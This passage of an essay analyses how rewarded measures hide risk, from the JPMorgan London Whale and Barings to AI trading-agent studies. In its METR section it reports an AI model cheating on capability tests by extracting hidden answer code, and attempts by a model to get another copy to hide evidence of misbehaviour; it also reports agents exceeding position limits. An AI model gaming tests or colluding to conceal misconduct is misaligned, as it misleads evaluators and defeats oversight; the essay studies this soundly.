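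The unit had five kinds of risk measure: VaR, two measures of sensitivity to credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay), stress tests and warnings based on actual losses. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches between January and April. One limit capped the loss from a 0.01 percentage point rise in credit spreads. The unit exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Managers generally ignored the breaches or raised the limits. Early in the year, another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager called the result "garbage".

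In January the unit's trades pushed the whole bank's VaR above its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the unit adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio had not become safer. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May, and its figure for the unit's average first-quarter VaR rose from $67 million to $129 million.

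The bank's final review, published in January 2013, found that staff had run the new model in a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the formula recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The review concluded that this error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not tell exactly how much the error had lowered VaR. It also found that the unit had pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly, which may have made them more willing to overlook problems.

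On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. According to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the bank's quarterly report, filed the same day, said its disclosure controls had been effective at the end of March. By July the total loss for the year had reached $5.8 billion, and the bank had lowered its first-quarter results because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the unit's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter "poor". By the end of the year the loss was at least $6.2 billion. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to three American authorities and one British one, and in October another $100 million to the American derivatives regulator.

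The case includes all three kinds of breach:

| Episode | Kind of breach |
|---|---|
| In January, VaR for the whole bank exceeds $125 million | Open breach |
| From January to April, the unit exceeds its credit-spread limit by growing amounts | Open breach |
| After the model change, reported VaR is well below its limit while the portfolio keeps growing | Breach in substance |
| In late March, the portfolio is too large to sell quickly, and further losses could push it past limits it still meets | Contingent breach |

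The last row is partly a judgement, because the portfolio was already over several limits by then. But stopping trading did not remove the risk. Most of the $6.2 billion loss came after Drew's order, as the existing positions lost value and the bank tried to reduce them.

The open breaches gave managers months of warning, and they could have acted on any of them, so the loss can't be blamed on VaR alone. But the model change removed one of those warnings without anyone having to reduce a position. The change may have been an honest mistake, but the unit had a reason to welcome the lower VaR figure and little reason to look for the error.

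### The case for simple limits

The JPMorgan case also supports simple limits. The bank's final review found that the Chief Investment Office had no limits specific to the credit portfolio on size, asset type or risk factor. A cap of, say, $60 billion on the portfolio's net size would have stopped its growth early in 2012. Applying the cap would not have required assumptions about how credit spreads move together, and the traders could not have met it by adopting a new model.

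Simple limits are also easy to enforce and understand. Software can compare the size of an order with a cap before sending it to the market, and the owner doesn't need a specialist to explain why an order was blocked. The cap can stop an order with an extra zero or a program that keeps buying because of a bug. It can also limit the losses from a bad strategy that nobody has recognised. For the agent that doubled its stake after each loss, a $100,000 cap on any single bet would cut the largest possible loss in a day from $255,750 to $127,750. That is still a quarter of the account, but the owner could have set the cap without knowing anything about the strategy.

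However, a crude limit treats some harmless positions as dangerous. Someone who buys puts to protect shares they own has reduced their risk, but a limit on the combined full size of all contracts would count the puts as extra exposure. If a limit blocks too many sensible trades, people will ask for exceptions, and the owner may get used to granting them.

### Why several crude limits are harder to game

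An agent under a single limit only has to find a risk that the limit doesn't measure. If the owner applies several crude limits with different weaknesses, the agent needs a position that looks small on all of them. Suppose the owner of a $500,000 account sets four limits and tests three positions against them. Two are the put sales described earlier, with a strike of $95 on shares priced at $100. The third is $400,000 of a small company's shares, which rarely trade, so their recorded price barely moves. The failures are in bold.

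| Position | VaR from a calm year (limit $15,000) | Leverage, with puts counted in full (limit 2) | Loss if prices fall 20% (limit $100,000) | Days needed to sell (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts on 10,000 shares | None | 1.9 | **$149,800** | 1 |
| Puts on 50,000 shares | None | **9.5** | **$749,000** | 1 |
| Rarely traded shares | Close to zero | 0.8 | $80,000 | **40** |

All three positions pass the VaR limit, but each fails at least one of the other limits. The leverage limit doesn't use past prices, so a calm year can't distort it. The limit on losses in a 20% fall doesn't require the owner to estimate how likely such a fall is, and the limit on selling time depends on trading volume. A single refined measure might combine this information more accurately, but an error like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet could distort the whole figure.

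An agent could still look for gaps between the limits. For example, puts with a strike of $75 lose nothing if the share falls by 20%, to $80. But with leverage capped at 2, the agent can sell puts on only 13,333 shares. If the share price drops to $60, the agent loses about $200,000, or 40% of the account. This is far more than the owner intended, but without the leverage limit, the number of puts and the resulting loss would have no ceiling.

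Adding limits helps only if their errors differ. In the running example, VaR and expected shortfall both come to 0.42% when the owner calculates them from the same calm year, so using both gives the owner hardly more protection than using one. Breaching a limit also needs to have consequences. The Chief Investment Office breached limits on all five of its kinds of risk measure while its portfolio kept growing.

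## Telling proxy optimisation apart from fraud, error and bad luck

A gamed reward is only one possible cause of a large loss after a run of good results. Suppose the owner of the put-selling account finds one evening that $100,000 is gone. The agent may have sold puts because its reward counted only daily profit. It may have lost the money weeks earlier and reported false values ever since. A software fault may have sent the same order fifty times. Or the owner may have chosen to sell puts at a good price, and then the market fell sharply. A gamed reward calls for a new reward, false values call for an independent valuation, and a software fault calls for better controls, but after bad luck the owner might change nothing.

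A loss alone is weak evidence of proxy optimisation. Suppose one agent in 20 sells crash insurance, which ruins its account on one day in 1,000, while the other 19 follow sound strategies that ruin theirs on one day in 10,000. Over 250 trading days, about 22% of the insurance sellers and 2.5% of the others are ruined. Because there are so many more of the others, only about a third of the ruined accounts belong to insurance sellers. The remaining 78% of insurance sellers finish the year unharmed, so an owner who investigates only after losses will miss most of them.

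### Four tests

The gain test is whether the neglected risk raised the rewarded measure. If it didn't, the reward can hardly have encouraged the actor to take that risk. Selling puts passes the test because the premium counts as profit. Leaving the office computers without a backup also exposes the owner to a loss, but it adds nothing to a trader's daily score.

The pricing test is whether the actor would have behaved differently if the reward had included a charge for the risk. In the running example, a fair charge for crash risk is $300 a day, more than the $250 the agent earns on an ordinary day, so an agent that had to pay it would stop. But an agent that estimates crashes to be ten times rarer than they are would calculate a charge of only $30 and continue. It therefore helps to run the test twice, once with the actor's own estimate of the risk and once with a better one. If a charge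 based on the actor's own estimate would have changed its behaviour, the reward was at fault. If only a charge based on the better estimate would have done so, the actor was also wrong about the odds. An owner can retrain a program with the charge included and see what it does, but with people the answer is always partly a guess.

The knowledge test is based on what the actor could have found out at the time. It mainly separates error from bad luck. It can't rule out a faulty reward, since a program can exploit one without knowing anything about the harm.

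The concealment test is whether anyone hid positions, values or risks from the owner. Concealment points to fraud, but it doesn't rule out a faulty reward, because a false report may be the quickest way to raise the rewarded measure. Wrong figures don't prove concealment, since they can also come from mistakes such as the spreadsheet error in the London Whale case.

### Integral's ratio and its false values

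Integral Investment Management, a Dallas firm, advertised its Sharpe ratio and apparently sold index puts. The legal record that followed is less clear-cut than the 2002 account by Goetzmann and colleagues, who relied on a newspaper report and presented the firm as a pure case of a gamed score.

The SEC's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, filed in June 2004, accused the manager, Conrad Seghers, of overstating the value of three funds by 13% to 77% a month for most of the period from June 2000 to September 2001. For the first few months, over 90% of the money was in cash or money market funds, in an account that made no trades until November. Investors' statements were still as much as $8.5 million too high, a gap that no option strategy could have produced.

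Honest error accounted for part of the later gaps. At the end of March 2001, the statements showed $69.8 million, while the SEC put the true value at $47.2 million. About $12.8 million of the difference came from the broker's mistakes. The other $9.8 million arose because the statements reported values even higher than the broker's faulty figures.

The funds also had real trading losses of over $10.4 million on Nasdaq 100 options between March and mid-July 2001, and another $10.2 million at a second broker by the end of September. In August, investors' statements showed $60.7 million when the funds held $34.2 million. The Art Institute of Chicago put $22.5 million into one fund after Seghers falsely assured its adviser that the broker's errors did not affect that fund, according to the SEC's *Conrad P. Seghers And James R. Dickey*. In October, Integral admitted that another of the funds had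 probably lost over 90% of its value.

A jury found Seghers liable for fraud in March 2006. The SEC's *In the Matter of Conrad P. Seghers* (2007) recounts that the trial court concluded he had acted knowingly or recklessly from 6 June 2001, the day the broker confirmed in writing that its statements were wrong. That July he wrote to investors of "respectable returns", and on 1 August he told his lawyer that the funds were "in the toilet". He appealed against the judgment.

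Integral therefore meets the gain test in two ways, since both option premiums and false values could raise reported returns. The pricing test is harder to apply. The SEC alleged that Seghers received $952,895 from fees, some of which depended on the funds' gains. But in the later proceeding, affidavits stated that he had received no fees, and the SEC's enforcement lawyers did not dispute this. He also lost over $900,000 of his own money. A better measure than the Sharpe ratio would not have protected investors in 2001, because they would have calculated it from false returns.

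The put seller more closely resembles the funds that sold options on S&P 500 futures and lost over $1 billion in February 2018. *SEC Settles Charges Against Fund Advisers and Portfolio Managers*, by the law firm Vedder Price, reports that the SEC accused the funds' advisers of misrepresenting the risks and how they managed them. The advisers settled without admitting or denying the charges. An option seller has less need to falsify valuations, because its profits are real until the crash, but it has a strong reason to understate the risk.

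### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost about $4.6 billion in 1998, but its earlier profits were real. John Meriwether founded it in 1994, and two of his partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund looked for similar bonds with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper bond, borrowed and sold the more expensive one, and waited for the gap to close. Each gap was tiny, so the fund borrowed a lot of money to increase its returns. After fees, it returned about 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996.

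At the end of 1997, LTCM handed back about $2.7 billion to investors but kept most of its positions, which raised its leverage and its potential return. In 1998 it held roughly $125 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of capital, so a 4% fall in the value of those assets could wipe out its capital. When Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps between their prices and those of riskier bonds widened almost everywhere at once. The fund lost 44% of its capital that month. On 23 September, fourteen banks and brokers agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

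LTCM was mainly a case of model error, which leverage made ruinous. Leverage clearly raised the fund's profits, and the managers took a quarter of them. But the partners also had more than $1 billion of their own money in the fund and measured its risk closely. Their models treated losses as large as the fund's as almost impossible. A risk charge based on those models would have changed little, while one that allowed for many similar funds selling at once would have forced LTCM to hold much smaller positions.

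LTCM's partners could have known some of what their models left out. Investors had fled to safe bonds before, and rivals had visibly copied the fund's trades. LTCM kept its positions secret to discourage such copying. This secrecy was not fraud, but it left each lender unaware of how much the others had at stake.

### Barings and Société Générale

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson lost £827 million in its Singapore office. His job was to earn small, nearly riskless profits from price differences between the Osaka and Singapore exchanges. From 1992 he put losses into an error account, number 88888, which he kept out of his reports to London. He sold options on the Japanese share index to raise cash. The hidden loss was about £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million a year later. For 1994 he reported a profit of about £28.5 million and was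 in line for a bonus of around £450,000. After the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, he kept increasing his bets that Japanese shares would recover.

Selling options brought in premiums, and Leeson had a financial reason to report profits. But a charge for risk would have done little, because the bank would have calculated it from books that appeared to contain almost no risk. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded it, so separating the two jobs would have helped more than any change to his bonus. As the losses grew, he also had to avoid discovery, and he would have wanted to win the money back even without a bonus.

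Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid gains as well as losses. He ended 2007 with about €1.4 billion of unreported profit. An agent that simply maximised reported profit would have reported all of it, but a figure that size would have revealed bets far beyond his authority. He hid the profit by entering fictitious trades that seemed to offset the real ones. He still reported enough profit to ask for a bonus of €600,000.

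By January 2008 Kerviel had bet about €50 billion on European share indices, more than the bank's stock market value. The bank found the positions that month and sold them over three days in a falling market, for a net loss of €4.9 billion. Kerviel said that his superiors had tolerated his trading while it made money. The courts convicted him of forgery and breach of trust, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's controls had been so poor. Whether a risk was concealed therefore depends partly on how closely the owner was checking for it.

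### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software installation error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the code that tracked when Power Peg had bought or sold enough, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had Power Peg, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on.

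The server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Staff then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

Power Peg was not optimising a reward, and its extra trades did not make Knight look more profitable. Adjusting bonuses for risk would not have stopped the server that morning. Nobody hid the problem either. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not act on them. The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the orders, so exceeding it did not block them. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000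 times the limit.

A profit reward could plausibly have contributed indirectly, because a firm that saves money on testing reports higher profits in every year without an accident. Showing that it did would take evidence that managers cut back on testing to improve their results. The SEC found poor procedures and a narrow response to earlier incidents, but carelessness could equally explain both.

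### Borrowed money and an AI boom

The hedge fund Situational Awareness collapsed in July 2026 after telling investors that it might take extreme risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 to bet on companies that would benefit from AI. Business Standard's *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes an investor document that set "no limits" on borrowing or on the concentration of the fund's investments. Days before the collapse, the fund reported a 439% return for the first half of the year, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

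When AI shares fell, lenders demanded money back, and the fund had to sell about $20 billion of shares within 30 hours. Business Standard reports that the fund had roughly $8 billion left, down from around $30 billion at the start of July. Mint's *Short selling, margin calls and…* reports a fall from $45 billion to about $10 billion. The $35 billion in Mint's headline may not all be trading losses, because a fund's assets can also fall for other reasons.

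Borrowing multiplied the fund's returns, and the danger was easy to see. Barclays turned the fund away as a client because it was too exposed to one industry. But Aschenbrenner appears to have believed in his bet, so a charge based on his own view of the risk might not have deterred him. Whether the reward was gamed also depends on what the fund's investors wanted. They had agreed to terms without limits. Aschenbrenner later told them that the fund had tried to stay within its risk parameters, but that this became harder as prices moved and buyers disappeared. If so, the portfolio had a contingent breach before the fall began.

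### Sales quotas, waiting times and an AI test

The same tests apply outside finance, where the neglected quantity may have no price at all.

| Case | Measure | What it left out | Delay before harm appeared | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's sales quotas | Accounts and other products sold | Whether customers wanted them | Weeks for customers charged fees, years for shareholders | Customers, dismissed staff and later shareholders |
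| Waiting-time targets at Bristol Eye Hospital | Wait for a first appointment | Wait for follow-up appointments | Months or years | Patients already under treatment |
| A 2026 test of an OpenAI model | Tasks completed | Whether the model kept to the rules | Until someone relies on the score | People who rely on the score |

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted every household to have eight of its products and gave branch staff demanding sales quotas. Many employees opened accounts without asking the customer. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees, and in September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over what may have been 2 million such accounts. It later raised the possible number of accounts to 3.5 million, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

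The quota counted an account on the day it opened. A sham account would have earned the employee nothing if the quota had counted only accounts that customers were still using a year later, so the conduct probably depended on the measure. The conduct was also fraud, since some staff forged signatures. Others gamed the measure without forgery, by talking customers into products they didn't need. The bank gained little, as its first refunds of fees on the suspect accounts came to only about $2.6 million.

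In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for English hospitals, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. At Bristol Eye Hospital, the target covered new patients but not follow-up visits, and the hospital met it partly by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that, as a result, at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years.

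Bristol's waiting times for new patients were accurate, but the National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine other hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. An auditor who checked only whether the figures were accurate would have caught those trusts and passed Bristol. The targets also did some good. Waiting times fell faster in England than in Scotland, where managers were under less pressure.

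In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, could not determine how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

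| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for breaking the rules, but counting it as failure may understate what the model could do if it followed them. Either choice could mislead someone judging whether the model is dangerous.

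Cheating raised the score, so the case meets the gain test. The pricing test remains open because METR changed the scoring only after the model had acted. Finding out whether a penalty would have changed the model's behaviour would require training or instructing it differently and testing it again. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the tester may be partly responsible. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, not necessarily from these tests, included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

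### Borrowing from the future

In each of these fields, the gain could be measured within days or weeks, while the harm came later, happened rarely or fell on somebody else. A trader can usually increase the gain much faster than a hospital or a bank branch can. A clinic with 600 follow-up appointments a month can cancel at most 600, and a bank employee has to open sham accounts one by one. An agent that sells puts can double today's premium by doubling its order size, up to its broker's limit. It receives that premium immediately, in exchange for taking on losses that may come next month or never.

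Finance also has an advantage in that many of these future losses have a market price, unlike a Bristol patient's sight. The premium on a put is what the buyer pays the seller to bear the risk of a sudden fall in price. If the owner deducts the market price of that insurance from the agent's profit, no profit is left to reward. An investigator can make the same deduction after a loss, using old positions and prices, and so remove some of the guesswork from the pricing test.

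Such prices are only a partial forecast because everyone in a market can be too optimistic at once. Before Situational Awareness collapsed, some banks had offered to lend it four to five times its capital, according to Mint. Prices also help only if someone independent collects them. Integral's funds had an outside administrator, but the administrator took the values from Seghers and told investors that it had not checked them.

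## What AI trading agents have been observed to do

The traders in most of these cases were people, and an investigator could only guess how they would have behaved under a different reward. AI agents are easier to study because a researcher can change one instruction or reward and run the same market again.

The findings of such an experiment depend on how profit affects the agent. If developers train the agent on profit, every gain or loss changes the program, whereas a language model that a user merely tells to trade stays the same whether it makes or loses money. In that case, the pressure for short-term profit comes from the wording of the prompt, leaderboards and users who keep the agent with the best recent results.

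### Agents trained on profit

The clearest experiment on trained agents comes from *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023), in which Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues from J.P. Morgan and other institutions used reinforcement learning to train traders in a simulated market. Traders that had not been through a price bubble during training learned to trade on short-term momentum, buying what had just risen, which made later bubbles bigger. Traders that had been through one acted more like value investors, who compare an asset's price with what it seems to be worth, and tended to dampen bubbles.

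The two groups differed in their training data, so this is a case of under-sampling. But the market was a simulation, and riding a bubble is only one way to take on tail risk.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. The coin game in which Baumann and colleagues' program learned to overbet dates from 2023 and is far simpler than a market. The recent work on hedging options trains agents to reduce their worst losses, so it provides little evidence about how an agent trained on profit alone would behave. The claim that such an agent would discover put selling in a real market, and do too much of it, still rests mainly on theory, small games and the behaviour of people.

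### Why keeping the winner is also optimisation

Users can push a group of agents towards hidden risk without training any of them. Suppose 100 users each run an agent with $500,000. Five agents sell puts and 95 hold the index fund. As in the earlier example, a put seller earns $250 on an ordinary day and an index-fund agent earns $150. At the end of each quarter, users whose agents rank in the bottom half replace them with copies of agents in the top half.

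If nothing else affects the results, the number of put sellers doubles each quarter, from 5 at the start of the year to 80 at the end. There is a 78% chance that no crash interrupts this. If a crash came the next day, the put sellers would lose $24 million in total, compared with $1.5 million if it had come at the start.

The users made the strategy with the higher recent reward more common in the group, as Q-learning does within a single program, although no agent learned anything. The reward did not account for risk. A single user who tries a new prompt each month and keeps the most profitable one does the same thing on a smaller scale.

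Recent results are also a poor guide to skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six language models trade large American shares over three historical periods, in 91 runs total. Returns from two runs that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical agents would finish about 7 points above the average. In the 2026 period, the best model's average return was only 8.7 points higher than the worst's.

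Past rank was no more useful on a live platform. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two fleets of cryptocurrency agents that their own research group built. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real money for 21 days in February and March. The second ran from June to August and had between 500 and 599 user-configured agents, most of which traded pretend money at live prices. An agent's rank in one period had almost no relation to its rank in the next, with a correlation of 0.018. These agents were instructed rather than trained, but the group plans to use its records to train a model by reinforcement learning.

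In practice, larger bets produce more extreme results, so a user who picks the leader after a good week tends to pick an agent with more leverage. If every agent took the same risk, chasing lucky ones would neither help nor harm the user.

A small commercial study contains a mild example. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined four agents that their company, Hygentra, ran from February to August. One agent had the best average return per trade in 10 of the 18 weeks they could rank. It also had the widest stop-losses, and they note that ranking agents by return per trade favours the one whose trades gain or lose the most. It was also the only agent to exceed its limit of five open positions, holding as many as seven and staying above the limit for 28 days. The breach was not hidden, but a user who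 looked only at returns would have kept this agent and probably never noticed the breach.

None of these studies tracked users moving money between agents. Selection can clearly favour risk, but the claim that it has already filled real platforms with agents that hide risk is conjecture.

### Leverage that ignored the market

The second fleet in Barton and colleagues' record traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. A trader sets aside collateral for each position, and the exchange liquidates the position, or forcibly closes it, if losses use up nearly all of that collateral. Leverage here means a position's size divided by its own collateral, so a position can have leverage of 5 even when the account's total exposure is modest.

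Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before the agent entered.

| | Calmest group | Most volatile group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of hourly price changes | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Share of positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

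With leverage of 5, a price move of about 20% against the position wipes out the collateral. If hourly changes are independent, a move of that size is about 13 times the standard deviation of a day's change in the calmest group, but only 2.3 times in the most volatile one. An agent trading in the most volatile group would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to stay as many standard deviations from liquidation as in the calmest group. A cap on leverage would have applied equally to both positions despite this difference in risk, so this is a likely source of breaches in substance.

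Liquidations ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions. Agents that followed momentum strategies with trading frequency set to the maximum had 62% of the liquidations, though they held only about 11% of the positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

The pursuit of profit explains little of the agents' leverage, which came mostly from settings that users had chosen. Users set their agent's risk tolerance with a five-level slider, and each level added about 0.4 to leverage. When users named a figure in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely. The agents failed to adjust their leverage when markets became more dangerous.

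One version of the prompt required agents to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position, but they chose the same position sizes as before. Agents stated this distance for 45% of the positions they opened. The exchange simulator liquidated 5.8% of those positions and 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably did not cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were about to trade aggressively.

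These agents lost about $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, after a standard fee. They did not show the pattern of steady profits followed by a rare disaster. In mid-August they made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. That sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders typically do.

The study has other weaknesses. The simulator left out the costs of moving the price and holding positions, and it liquidated accounts later than the real exchange would have. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same model, so the results may reflect that model more than language models in general. Barton and colleagues have also retracted three earlier findings, although they disclose this and correct for several common statistical errors.

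### Two shares, one bet

An agent can also take a large risk by treating similar investments as separate. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* tested this with TradeArena, a simulator that records what an agent wants to buy, what an automatic risk check allows, and what happens next. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions about 51 US stocks.

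Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two main classes of shares, whose returns had a correlation of 0.994 in this data. At one point GPT-5.5 requested a combined position in the two worth 160% of the account, which for a $500,000 account would be $800,000 in a single company. The risk check cut the request to 9.5%. GPT-5.5 also requested 160% in Exxon and Chevron, whose returns had a correlation of 0.905. Gemini requested 100% in Alphabet's two classes at one step and 100% in the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's at another.

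The models usually justified each share on its own merits, such as its recent rise, and rarely mentioned how the shares moved together. This was a general weakness in building a portfolio, since nothing rewarded the models for hiding risk. With a weaker check, though, the result could be much the same as if they had been rewarded for it. The simulator capped each share at 8% of the account but approved 9.5% in Alphabet because it counted the company's two share classes separately. If the owner meant the cap to apply to each company, the holding exceeded the intended limit.

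The forty decisions cover little more than a week of trading, which is enough to reveal the mistake but too little to show how often it would cost money. The experiment included only two language models, and the study has a single author.

### What happens without a risk check

TradeArena can also run an agent with the risk check switched off. Most of these runs, including the comparison in 120 simulated markets mentioned earlier, used a fixed trading rule instead of a language model. The more revealing test used real prices for the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether over four overlapping two-year periods.

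| Period | Return with check | Return without check | Largest fall with check | Largest fall without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

Judging by either of the last two periods alone, an owner would have preferred the version without a check, even after comparing each version's largest fall. Only the first period, which included a collapse in cryptocurrency prices, showed how much the check could save. A record without a bad period can therefore lead an owner to remove a useful safeguard, even if nobody wants more risk.

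*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* tested only two language models without the risk check, for 52 weekly decisions each. One lost 16.6% without the check and 30.6% with it. The other lost 8.9% without it and 10.3% with it. Each model's largest fall was deeper without the check, by 1.7 and 4 percentage points. The smaller overall losses without the check fit the idea that a risk check reduces profit in ordinary times, but with so few runs the differences could easily be due to chance.

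### False and missing warnings

The same study tested whether language models use information about their own risk. Five models each traded the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether for 52 weeks in each of three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained accurate reports of how often the risk check had cut or blocked the model's trades. In the second, the reports had the same format but false figures. In the third, there were no reports.

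| Model | Return with true reports | Return with false reports | Return with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |

Three models did best with true reports. GLM-5 did better with false reports or none, but by about one point at most. Gemini did much better with false reports or none, although true reports made it more cautious. Late in the year, its target positions totaled 61% of the account with true reports, 89% with false ones and 101% with none. Someone tuning Gemini's prompt for profit would therefore have removed the accurate warnings.

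This result is fragile, however. In another experiment that also used true reports, Gemini lost 19.9% instead of 30.8%, a difference larger than the apparent benefit of false reports. Every run lost money, and each combination in the table was run only once. The author also accessed the models through Poe, an intermediary service that may have altered the prompts or answers.

In a further test, three of the models received severe false warnings about repeated risk violations. All three took smaller positions late in the year, even though nothing in their actual records justified this. GPT-5.5 and Claude also each earned about 9 percentage points less than they did with true reports. Language models respond to warnings about risk, but they may not check them against their own records. An owner who relies on such reports has to make sure they are accurate.

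### Behaviour after a loss

People often take more risk to win back what they have lost, as Leeson did at Barings. Naja and colleagues looked for this in 2,627 positions closed by Hygentra's four agents. Each agent set a stop-loss when it opened a position. For three of the agents, the median distance to the stop was the same after a loss as after a win. For the fourth, it narrowed from 1.25% after a win to 1% after a loss. Two losses in a row made no further difference. Across all four agents, 97.5% of the total loss, measured in percentage returns, fell within the stops the agents had declared.

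This is some of the best evidence against the idea that profit-seeking agents inevitably become reckless, but the records lack the size of about 89% of the positions. An agent that buys $10,000 of an asset with a 1% stop risks about $100. If it loses and then buys $20,000 with the same stop, its risk doubles but the distance to the stop stays the same. An agent could therefore double its stake after every loss and still pass this test.

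Naja and colleagues also found that the agents did not trade more often after losing. The share of trades that followed a loss was almost equal to the share of trades that lost money. For an agent that holds one position at a time, this comparison cannot detect a change in trading speed, because each loss has only one next trade, however soon it comes. Hygentra's agents sometimes held several positions at once, so the test can detect some changes, but the time between a loss and the next trade would be a better measure.

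The agents' steadiness may also come more from their instructions than from the model's judgement. People configured the strategy, the risk rules and the limits, and software closed the trades. For 13 days in August, a configuration change switched off the software's stop-losses and profit targets while cryptocurrency prices rose sharply. One agent's total for the whole period is positive only if it includes trades that closed during those days. Ranking agents by profit would have rewarded that agent for results from days when its controls were not working.

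Hygentra sells trading agents, and only 18% of the positions in its study involved real orders. The study is still more useful than a list of returns because it reports the open breach and the switched-off controls.

TradeArena provides some independent support. After the risk check cut or blocked a trade, all five models in the main comparison proposed smaller total positions at the next step, with average reductions of 17% to 48% of the account. Some of this decline would happen anyway, because the check tends to be triggered when a model has proposed an unusually large position.

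### Default caution

Some users complain instead that their language-model agents are too timid and take risks only when pushed. These reports can't show how common the problem is, since a user whose agent trades as expected has little reason to write about it. Wang's experiment provides a better measure because its standard prompt described the task without specifying a trading style.

On an average day, the agents held 57% of their money in shares in 2026, 44% in the falling market of 2022 and 49% in 2020. The rest stayed in cash, which earned interest. Individual runs ranged from 2% to 98% in shares, so the agents were not consistently cautious. The prompt described market conditions with labels such as "uncertain" and "risk-off", which may have encouraged the agents to hold cash.

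Holding cash explains much of the agents' results. All six models lost less than the S&P 500 on average in 2022, but earned less than the index in 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best average return in 2022, when it invested so little that its results barely moved with the market. It had the second-worst return in 2026. Neither result is strong evidence about its skill, and Haiku had only one comparable run in each period.

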